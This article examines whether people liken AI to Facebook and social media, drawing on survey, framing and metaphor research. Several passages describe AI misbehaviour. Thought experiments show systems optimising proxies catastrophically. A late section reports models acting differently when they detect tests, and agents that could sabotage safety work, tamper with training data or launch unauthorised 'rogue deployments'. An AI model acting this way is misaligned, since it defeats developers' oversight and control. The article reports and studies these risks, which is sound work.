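# Seeing AI as Another Facebook: Public Associations, News Framing and Concern about Unfriendly AI

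## Background: unfriendly AI, social media feeds and news framing

People worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons. Some researchers warn of "unfriendly AI", a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. Many other people hear "AI" and think of a large technology company's app that takes their data, spreads falsehoods and harms children. They know such products from social media, and Facebook is the best-known example. Both groups may tell a pollster that AI concerns them, but a law that satisfied one group might do little for the other.

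*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research mainly from the United States and Britain, calls AI a "varied and shifting concept" and warns that survey results depend heavily on how the question is asked. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists among people's worries privacy harms, unfair outcomes and over-reliance, which they have already seen happen, and "rogue AI", the usual newspaper name for unfriendly AI, which they have not. Specialists lean more towards the rogue AI concern. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they typically use "loss of control" to mean a takeover by capable AI systems with the wrong goals. It is an open question whether long experience of Facebook helps or hinders people in understanding that danger.

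### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The terms "Friendly" and "unFriendly" AI come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2001 worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied "Friendly" to the behaviour of systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A Friendly AI acts in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. An "unFriendly" AI is one built without the design principles he proposed, or one in which Friendliness has failed catastrophically.

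The terms "Friendly" and "unfriendly" can both mislead. A Friendly AI need not be personable or fun to be with, as Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* points out, so charm alone does not make a chatbot Friendly. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile, either. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the idea, cited the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as unFriendly, but the example in Yudkowsky's glossary that best explains the idea involves no hostility. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was then open. More computing power would help, so the system turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky recalled hearing a version of this example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

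The argument for worrying about unfriendly AI rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence does not guarantee good values, so a very able system could pursue almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources, and people are made of material it could use. Alignment Forum's *Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence* concludes that almost any powerful general-purpose AI would be lethal unless its programmers had explicitly made it benevolent. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps in the argument he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge.

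Researchers today more often use the broader term misalignment, which means a gap between what a system in fact optimises and what its makers or users want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of developers who train an AI to make humans smile. The AI may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well as happy people do, and a sufficiently powerful system would then cover the solar system with smiley faces. The smile is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people actually want. Unfriendly AI is misalignment in a sufficiently powerful system, while the same gap between proxy and purpose in a weak system can be merely irritating.

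Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper separates misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. It defines misalignment more narrowly than usual, because the system must "knowingly" cause harm that its developer did not intend, though it stretches "knowingly" to include a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct. If the system causes harm without realising it, the paper calls that a mistake.

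A social media feed that makes its users miserable does not clearly fit any category in this scheme. Nobody instructed it to do harm, and it is odd to describe ranking software as doing harm "knowingly". It probably fits best under what Shah and colleagues call structural risk, where harm arises from incentives and from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Under the wider definition of misalignment, the feed is misaligned if its ranking optimises something its users do not want.

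The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A system that reliably does what people ask will also do it for people with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques need not do so in principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates the two problems. According to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it classes loss of control as a malfunction, criminal use of AI as malicious use, and effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks.

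### Feeds and the reputation of Facebook

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes such systems as the engine of Facebook and YouTube, and says TikTok runs almost purely on one (*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Because there are always more posts than anyone could read, the software uses a person's past behaviour to predict which ones they will click on, comment on, share or keep watching, and puts the likeliest near the top. These measured actions are called engagement. Each platform ranks posts in its own way, as the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes (2025). Recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, and AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* says they are probably the form that most shapes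 people's experience online. They help people find what interests them, but critics blame them for social division and compulsive phone use.

Two scandals made Facebook the symbol of these complaints. In March 2018, newspapers in London and New York reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of those users had not taken the quiz themselves but were friends of people who had. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million, and in 2019 American regulators fined the company $5 billion.

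In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began a series of articles about internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left the company. Some contained Facebook's own research on how Instagram, its photo-sharing app, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. In others, employees warned that a change to the feed's ranking had rewarded angry posts. Haugen told a Senate committee that October that the company put profit ahead of safety. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month.

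The Cambridge Analytica case was close to misuse, because outsiders exploited Facebook's data for their own ends. The warnings about angry posts described something closer to misalignment, in which the software worked as designed but produced results that many of its designers did not want. The public remembers both as one story about a careless company, and someone who thinks of Facebook when AI comes up may have either in mind.

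### Frames, agendas and analogies

Most people learn about advanced AI from the news, and researchers have long distinguished two ways that news can influence people. One is through framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, the rebels' conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

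Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the programme under which 400 people would certainly die.

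A reporter can frame AI in the same way without getting a fact wrong. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, one article may describe a company that put growth before children and propose fines and age limits, while another may describe engineers who cannot reliably control what their systems learn and propose slower development. In Entman's account, what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes, because readers seldom supply a missing explanation themselves. Slate Star Codex's *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* (2014) parodies journalists who replace a vast danger with a small, familiar one. In one of its mock reports, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and could also, if the bombs hit factories, put thousands of people out of work. The blogger conceded, however, that real coverage had been better than he expected.

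Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own mental categories. They can remember an idea that fits those categories after a single mention, and may not notice one that doesn't, however often a newspaper repeats it. A reader who already sees AI, like Facebook, as something technology companies do to us may take an article about loss of control as another about a greedy company.

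Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested for it during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the main problems facing the government, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with campaign coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts. Voters' emphasis on each issue closely matched the emphasis in major news stories, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate took their issues only from news about that candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the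 news as a whole better.

McCombs and Shaw did not regard this correlation as proof. They had compared a group of voters with a body of news over a few weeks, and the correlation could also arise if editors chose stories to match their readers' concerns. Later research suggests that news may influence people's attitudes as well as which issues they consider important. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites studies and polls in which public attitudes to new technologies "mirror the news media's stance".

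People use analogies to apply beliefs about a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one. Someone who sees a resemblance between a chatbot and Facebook, perhaps only that both are on the same phone, fills the gaps in what they know about the chatbot with what they know about Facebook: how it makes money, whom it hurts and who should answer for it. The legal researcher Matthijs Maas has collected 55 terms that people use for AI, from "black box" to "organism", each with connotations from something more familiar. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports his example of the word "cyberspace", which made the internet sound like a domain of conflict beside land, sea and air, and so helped the American military justify its part in cybersecurity. If officials call AI a "product", they can apply existing product safety law, but they may overlook dangers that arise during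 development.

Maas accepts that regulators can hardly avoid comparing AI with earlier technologies. Applying a belief about an earlier technology to AI is sound if the belief rests on a feature the two share. If two products are both funded by advertising, it is reasonable to expect both companies to want users to stay longer. But having the same owner is not evidence of whether either product could resist an attempt to shut it down.

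### Three ways of likening AI to social media

Calling AI "another Facebook" can be a remark about companies, meaning that AI is a similar product from similar firms. The firms do overlap, since Meta and Google build both feeds and language models. The comparison mostly carries over an expectation about motives. Edelson's *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* compares feeds to cars. In both, the company's business model drives the design, and the safest choice is not always the most profitable. The low to middling trust in technology companies that Dreksler and colleagues found would also fit this reading. But a company's conduct does not determine whether its machine is dangerous, and even a conscientious company can lose control of a dangerous one.

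The comparison can also be about harms, such as lost privacy, dependence or damage to children, and those harms can be severe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that social media were machines for grabbing attention and that AI systems can be machines for capturing intimacy. In this argument, the intimacy machines are "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction" that could destroy the foundations of society if they are not regulated. The machines Harari fears do what their designers built them to do and need not escape anyone's control, so a person can find AI terrifying on these grounds without thinking about unfriendly AI.

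The third comparison is between mechanisms. A feed optimises engagement rather than what its users would value on reflection, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's example optimises smiles. An even closer example of his is an AI with a "reward button" that someone presses whenever it pleases users, which ends up filling the solar system with records of its own reward. Feeds are hard to repair for a related reason. Aligning recommendation algorithms with complex human values usually involves trade-offs and unforeseen consequences, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The comparison between mechanisms is the only one of the three that leads towards the researchers' worry, but it is easy to overstate, because a feed ranks posts, whereas the systems Yudkowsky had in mind make plans.

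A person may accept any of these comparisons and reject the others. Someone who distrusts Meta may think its chatbot is technically trivial. An engineer who sees the same proxy problem in feeds and chatbots may have no complaint about the companies.

### AI in December 2026

In 2001, a machine that made real-world plans was a thought experiment. As of December 2026, companies sell AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it. Such systems have also become harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when a task is a test and may then behave differently than in ordinary use, so a good test result gives less assurance.

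*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published in November, warns of what could happen if companies hand AI research over to agents whose goals are subtly wrong. Such agents could slow down safety work or tamper with training data, passing the fault on to a more capable successor that could do the same. The paper also quotes an assessment that the agents companies already use internally plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning AI systems that run without their developers' permission.

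## What people picture when they hear "AI"

Few people mention Facebook or other social media when researchers ask them what AI is. Facebook may still shape their opinions, because naming an example of AI is different from saying what AI resembles. Researchers have asked about both. They have also asked people which products on a list use AI, and asked poll respondents what they had in mind when they answered. The answers have changed considerably since 2018, when ChatGPT did not exist and Facebook was in the middle of a scandal.

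### Facebook's AI before ChatGPT

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed American opinion for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford University, and published the results in 2019. According to the center's *Executive summary*, 2,000 adults completed the survey between 6 and 14 June 2018, less than three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

Zhang and Dafoe divided these people at random into four groups and gave each group one term: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. They left the term undefined, and respondents ticked whichever of ten technologies they thought used it. All ten do use AI or machine learning. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the shares who ticked each one. For three of the groups they were, in percent:

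| Technology | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 |
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 |
| Drones without a human controller | 53 | 65 | 49 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 |
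| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 |

The 493 people in the AI group most often ticked machines that talk or steer themselves. Only 36 percent ticked Facebook photo tagging, which recognised faces in users' pictures. They ticked recommendations least often, although that item is the most like a social media feed, which is also a recommender system. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about Facebook's feed.

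The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests three reasons why so few people recognised everyday AI. Some respondents may not have been paying attention, and others may not have known how these products work. The third possible reason is the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace.

Inattention certainly played a part. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that people who took an unusually short or long time over the survey ticked fewer items, and even in the robotics group only 62 percent ticked social robots. But careless answers should lower every figure, and they do not easily explain why people ticked virtual assistants so much more often than photo tagging. Forty-five percent of the automation group ticked recommendations, compared with 28 percent of the AI group, so many people evidently knew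 that a machine was choosing films for them but did not think of it as AI. This fits the AI effect, though it would also fit a belief that AI is something you can talk with.

Someone could therefore have used Facebook every day for ten years and sincerely told a pollster that they had no experience of AI. They may have learned from the feed how software holds people's attention, but they had not connected that with AI. People did have a view of the company, however. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, Facebook scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 3, the lowest score. Technology companies in general scored 1.44 and Microsoft 1.40. In 2018, Facebook's reputation already affected opinion about who should build AI, even though most people did not associate its software with AI.

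Later surveys suggest that many people still overlook AI in familiar products. Pew Research Center (2023), an American polling organisation, tested people in December 2022 with six multiple-choice questions about AI in everyday life. Thirty percent got all six right and 31 percent got two or fewer; the average was 3.7. In August 2023 YouGov described ten technologies, all of which could count as AI, to 1,000 Americans and asked which were examples of it. Seventy-six percent said a chatbot that answers customers' questions was an example, but only 46 percent said the same of a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep.

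In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Ellyn Maese of the polling company Gallup reports that Gallup asked nearly 4,000 adults in late 2024 whether they had used a product with AI in the past week. Thirty-six percent said yes, 50 percent said no and 14 percent were unsure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product that commonly contain AI, and 99 percent had used at least one of them that week, including 81 percent who had used social media.

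Maese concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans use AI without realising it. That is a little harsh, since the six products Gallup asked about include weather apps, and someone who checks the forecast and says they have not used AI is not really confused. Gallup did not ask whether people thought each product contained AI, so its figures cannot show how many social media users know that AI chooses their posts. But half of those who said they had used no AI had used five or six of the products, and many of them had probably used social media.

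### From robots to chatbots

When asked for their own example of AI, people now name chatbots more and robots less than they used to. In another YouGov poll of 1,000 people in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, respondents chose what they thought of first from a list of ten options. Robotic automation led with 20 percent, followed by text-generation tools with 13 percent and customer support chatbots with 10 percent. Americans aged 45 and over were the most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults more often chose text tools.

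In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name, without a list of options, "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Twenty-nine percent named chatbots. Robots and science fiction came next with 8 percent, followed by images and videos with 7 percent, and generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with 6 percent. Two percent, or roughly 100 people, named social media, and 1 percent named technology companies. Less than half a percent named AI agents, which had become a large part of the industry's business.

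The science fiction answers in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) included *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two films about machines that turn on people. Some of the 8 percent who gave science fiction answers may have had something like unfriendly AI in mind, though naming a film does not show whether someone takes the danger seriously. Another 4 percent gave a negative opinion of AI instead of an example.

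The 2 percent figure for social media is good evidence that few people regard it as a leading case of AI, but we can't infer much from it about whether they think AI will turn out like social media. Pew asked for a type of AI, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" may believe that its maker, OpenAI, will treat users just as Facebook did. In the same survey, 14 percent said they used Meta AI, the chatbot made by Facebook's owner, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT.

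People mostly use chatbots for different things than social networks. Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots. Of those users, 86 percent searched for information with them, while 20 percent sought emotional support or advice and 8 percent companionship. Such people are more likely to compare a chatbot with a search engine than with a social media feed. Regular use also teaches them little about how the technology works. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34 percent of Americans could say what "LLM" (large language model) stands for, compared with 41 percent of daily AI users.

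### Tools, brains and thieves

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked for comparisons rather than the examples Pew asked for, so their study is the more direct test of whether people think of AI as another Facebook. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Because of technical problems, they had data for only twelve of the sixteen months.

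Participants read that people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts, then completed the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. They ended up with about 11,790 metaphors from 12,933 participants. Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then grouped most of the answers into 50 clusters by similarity. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors".

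The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and to a brain, with 10 percent each. A search engine had 9 percent, an assistant and a robot 8 percent each, and a computer 7 percent. Fewer people compared AI to a library (5 percent), a genie (4 percent), a child (4 percent), a friend (2 percent) or a god (1 percent). The least common of the 20 was a thief, with 57 answers, or half a percent. Many of those answers were about AI copying artists' work or taking jobs.

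Neither social media nor any company that runs a social network is among the 20. Google appears, but as a search engine. One participant likened AI to an echo chamber, a common complaint about social media, but meant that AI repeats what people have told it, so the researchers put the answer under "mirror". The closest thing to the public's idea of Facebook is in a cluster about forces that shape the future, where one participant called AI a fad that would mostly serve "to advance data security violations for companies that already make too much money". Another compared it to the arrival of smartphones and expected it to make everyone lazier.

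The wording of the question may have discouraged people from mentioning Facebook. A calculator is a more natural answer than a company to a question about how AI *works*, even for someone who distrusts the company. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the 20 clusters, and some of those may have mentioned social media. But "thief" formed its own cluster with 57 answers, so a Facebook cluster would probably have appeared if even one participant in a hundred had compared AI to Facebook.

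Over the period, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a god, a child or a robot, and less often to a computer, a search engine, a mirror or a synthesizer (something that combines ingredients). Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". By this measure, human-like descriptions became 34 percent more common. They also scored each answer's warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41 percent and competence fell by 8 percent.

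The warmth score is rough. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. These errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, and the growing popularity of "friend" and "teacher" supports the same conclusion without relying on the score. The picture of AI as a friend has also persisted. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2026 survey from Imagining the Digital Future, includes comments from people asked whether AI was a friend. One wrote: "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." Critics of Facebook have long complained about how much it knows about its users, so a technology's knowledge of its users can evidently prompt either trust or complaint.

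Participants in the metaphor study also reported how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. The best predictor of both was how often they already used AI, followed by how warm and competent their metaphor was. People whose metaphor was "brain" or "god" tended to trust AI more and be more willing to adopt it, while those whose metaphor was "thief" tended to be lower on both. "Friend", "teacher", "assistant" and "library" also predicted trust, but apparently because these images are warm or competent.

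These links are modest. Age, sex, race, the passage of time and use of AI together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 6, to 21 percent. The same factors explained 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. The study also cannot show whether people trust AI because they think of it as, say, a helpful friend, or choose a friendly comparison because they already trust it. And since everyone wrote a metaphor before answering the other questions, the metaphor could have swayed their answers.

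### What poll respondents were thinking of

Two people who picture different things when they hear "AI" can give opposite answers to a poll without disagreeing. Second Raven tried to find out how often this happens in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On 30 October 2025, the firm used a question from the polling company Ipsos to ask 500 American adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had been picturing.

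Most respondents had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some of a futuristic AI unlike anything they used. Respondents differed more in whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered. Sixty-four percent, or about 320 people, had considered only effects on individuals, such as whether AI saved them time. Of these, 62 percent agreed that AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. The other 36 percent, about 180 people, had given at least some thought to society. Of that group, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

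Overall, 50 percent of respondents agreed, and nearly four-fifths of them were thinking about their own use. If everyone had answered as the socially minded group did, agreement would have been 31 percent.

Second Raven overstates the difference between the two groups when it calls their answers "nearly opposite". The gap between 62 and 31 percent is far too wide to be chance, even in a sample this small. But the 39 to 31 percent split within the socially minded group, which has about 180 people, could be due to chance. It would be fairer to call that group divided and the other enthusiastic. The firm also says its overall result "looked familiar", although it reports that Ipsos found Americans split 42 to 41 in 2025.

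The firm's claim that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about is harder to accept, because people explained themselves only after answering. Someone who had just said that AI does more harm than good would naturally mention lost jobs when asked why, even if they hadn't been thinking about jobs when they answered. Second Raven also sells interviews of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss something. A better test would be to ask a random half of the respondents to consider society before they answer.

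Among social worries, people mentioned jobs most often. Privacy and surveillance were close behind, often because of a personal experience that had felt intrusive. Several people feared that large platforms would take most of the gains, and people repeatedly raised misinformation and election manipulation. Apart from jobs, these worries resemble complaints about Facebook. The firm does not describe any concerns about AI escaping human control.

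In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported in *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, 49 percent of American adults said AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49 percent said it is "very different" from earlier advances and threatens to harm humans and society.

Each of Gallup's options combines two claims, so this even split doesn't show how many people think AI resembles earlier technology. One option is that AI is familiar and will do good, and the other is that it is new and will do harm. A person who sees AI as another Facebook believes that it is familiar *and* harmful, and has to choose an option that matches only half of that view. The results don't show which option these people chose.

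Some people who see AI as "just the latest" advance still expect it to be a bigger one than the internet. In the same survey, 56 percent expected AI to change society more than the internet had, and 59 percent more than the smartphone. Either share plus the 49 percent who chose "just the latest" comes to more than 100, so some people must have given both answers.

Opinion varied much more with use than with age or sex. Seventy-one percent of those who used generative AI daily called it just another advance, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. The gap between users and non-users was 27 points for virtual assistants and about 20 points for personalised content, such as apps that recommend films and products. So using recommender systems is also associated with a relaxed view of AI, but less strongly than using chatbots is.

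Gallup infers that people may become more accepting of AI as more of them use it. That may be true, but people who expect the worst of AI are also less likely to try it, which alone would produce a gap in opinion between users and non-users. Wider use has not uniformly improved opinions of AI since then. Since 2023, Ipsos has asked Americans to choose words from a list to describe works made with AI. ChatGPT helped write the list and added negative words only when told to. Respondents now choose the negative words more often. Whether people like AI more or less than social media is a separate question from what they think AI is.

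### A tool or a mind

Specialists do not share a single picture of AI either. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, the earliest from 2018. The study covers professionals and people who write in public, so it shows which pictures are in circulation but not how many ordinary people hold each one.

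The topics range from robot vacuum cleaners and cancer treatment to social media, and one covers existential risk, with words such as "singularity" and "wipe out". On a social network, the researchers point out, "AI" may mean the feed that selects posts, a fake user that posts as if it were human, or a subject that people are discussing. Investors may see the feed as an exciting feature, while parents may see it as a threat to their children's mental health. In the Twitter topic about technology leaders, the word closest to the centre is "Zuckerberg", the name of Facebook's founder.

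Some familiar comparisons come from professionals who work in AI. One, called Meera in the study, tells her family that she sells data. Another, Deepak, says he does something like software engineering, because several of his uncles do that and they all spend the day on laptops. Neither description is false, but a relative who heard only that would have little reason to suspect that AI differed from any other computer business.

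Anthis and colleagues sort the disagreements into three debates. The debate about method is over whether developers design what an AI does from the top down or its abilities emerge as they add computing power. In the debate about mind, views range from AI as an ordinary software tool to AI as a human-like "digital mind". The debate about morality is mostly over whether to slow development or speed it up.

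A person's position on the first two affects whom they blame when something goes wrong. Edward, an interviewee, regarded AI as a collection of methods with no moral component. A government could use it to track dissidents, and a biologist could use it to count whales. This view implies that all harm from AI comes from misuse. Another interviewee, Paul, had sat on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. He thought the guilty party was whoever gave the order. The committee broke up in stalemate, by his account partly because other members were frustrated that they could not make the AI into a moral agent.

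Neither picture fits a harmful social media feed, which has no mind and may cause harm that nobody ordered, so people who know only these two pictures will tend to look for someone at the company to blame.

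## How experience of social media carries over to opinions of AI

Few Americans name social media as an example of AI or compare AI to it, but they rate the two much alike. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult US citizens how six technologies had affected society and their own lives. These are the percentages who called the effects positive or negative:

| Technology | Society: positive | Society: negative | Own life: positive | Own life: negative |
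|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77 | 5 | 72 | 5 |
| The internet | 65 | 16 | 72 | 8 |
| Smartphones | 61 | 21 | 66 | 13 |
| Television | 56 | 15 | 55 | 9 |
| AI | 29 | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| Social media | 26 | 53 | 35 | 30 |

The negative figures for the first four technologies are sums of rounded percentages from YouGov's full results, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), so each may be off by a percentage point.

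AI and social media are the only two technologies that more people thought bad for society than good. When it came to their own lives, slightly more people called each technology good than bad. At least 23 percent of the sample must have thought social media bad for society but not for themselves. Much of what people hold against social media therefore comes from other people's experiences or from what they have read.

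Similar ratings do not prove that one opinion caused the other, or even that the same people hold both. In YouGov's results, 53 percent thought social media bad for society and 43 percent thought the same of AI. Those figures add up to less than 100 percent, so the two groups could be entirely different people. That is very unlikely, but the size of the overlap is unknown because YouGov's tables break the answers down by characteristics such as age, race and party, not by answers to other questions.

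The breakdowns do allow a rough test. If dislike of social media were the main source of dislike of AI, groups that are harder on one should be harder on the other. These are the percentages in each group who thought each technology bad for society, again as sums of rounded shares:

| Group | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 41 | 40 |
| Aged 30–44 | 54 | 46 |
| Aged 45–64 | 57 | 43 |
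| Aged 65 and over | 56 | 43 |
| No degree | 46 | 42 |
| College degree | 64 | 46 |
| Democrats | 53 | 48 |
| Republicans | 55 | 39 |
| White | 58 | 47 |
| Black | 34 | 33 |
| Hispanic | 43 | 35 |

Only the differences by race fit the prediction well. White respondents were the most negative about both social media and AI, but they may just be more sceptical of technology in general, since they were also more negative than Black respondents about smartphones (24 to 14 percent). Graduates were much more negative than other people about social media but only slightly more negative about AI. Adults under 30 were the least likely of any age group to call social media's effect on society "very negative" (15 percent) and the most likely to say this of AI (25 percent), though the age differences on AI are small.

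Group averages can hide a link between individuals' opinions. Within every age group, the people who dislike social media could still be the ones who dislike AI. Testing this requires measuring both attitudes in the same people and reporting how they correlate, but research on opinion of AI has mostly examined other factors. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, related Americans' concerns about AI to their use of chatbots, their trust in science, their gender, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. MediaPost's *In AI We Trust, Or Not* mentions bad experience of social media only as one of several theories "floating around" about why so few Americans trust AI.

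### Goodwill towards technology, 1999 to 2022

In his 2026 essay *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the present hostility to AI is unusual. He cites students booing Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for heralding AI in a graduation speech, and a survey by Pew Research Center (2026) in which Americans were gloomy about AI. Pew commented that new technology often meets with both curiosity and scepticism, but Krugman replies that Pew's own earlier surveys show Americans used to welcome new information technology. They liked computers in 1999, and in 2015, when social media were still fairly new, 71 percent thought technology companies were good for the country. By 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, he writes, "that goodwill had evaporated".

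Pew's reports from 1999 largely support his view. Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* found that 61 percent of adults liked computers and technology and only 6 percent disliked them. Among people already online, 79 percent liked them. Later that year, Pew's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* found that 69 percent considered the internet a change for the better and 87 percent said the same of the computer.

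But Americans did not welcome every invention. Only 48 percent thought nuclear energy was a change for the better, and 15 percent thought so of cloning sheep. Some were uneasy even about information technology. Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999) reports that 39 percent thought growing reliance on technology was bad, because people would depend on it too much and life would become too complicated. So Krugman is right about computers and the internet, and Pew's comment fairly describes new technology in general.

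Americans' goodwill toward technology companies later declined but did not disappear. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.*, the share who thought these companies were good for the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019, while the share who thought they were bad for it rose from 17 to 33 percent. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) shows that opinion was almost evenly divided by October 2022, with 49 percent positive and 47 percent negative.

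Part of the rise in negative answers after 2019 may come from a change in survey method. In 2019, 18 percent volunteered that the companies' effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion, but in 2022 only about 4 percent gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. Pew has also published two sets of party figures for 2019. In one, 54 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans were positive, and in the other, 58 percent of each party were, so Pew seems to have run two separate series.

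In the series that continues to 2022, Democrats stayed at 58 percent and Republicans fell to 40. Krugman attributes the public's change of opinion to the psychological and social harm done by social media and to "enshittification", a popular term for the way products get worse as companies extract more money from their users. Many Republicans probably objected instead to what they saw as political censorship. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72 percent of Americans said social media sites were likely to be censoring political views on purpose, and in January 2021 Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Pew did not ask people why they had changed their minds about the companies.

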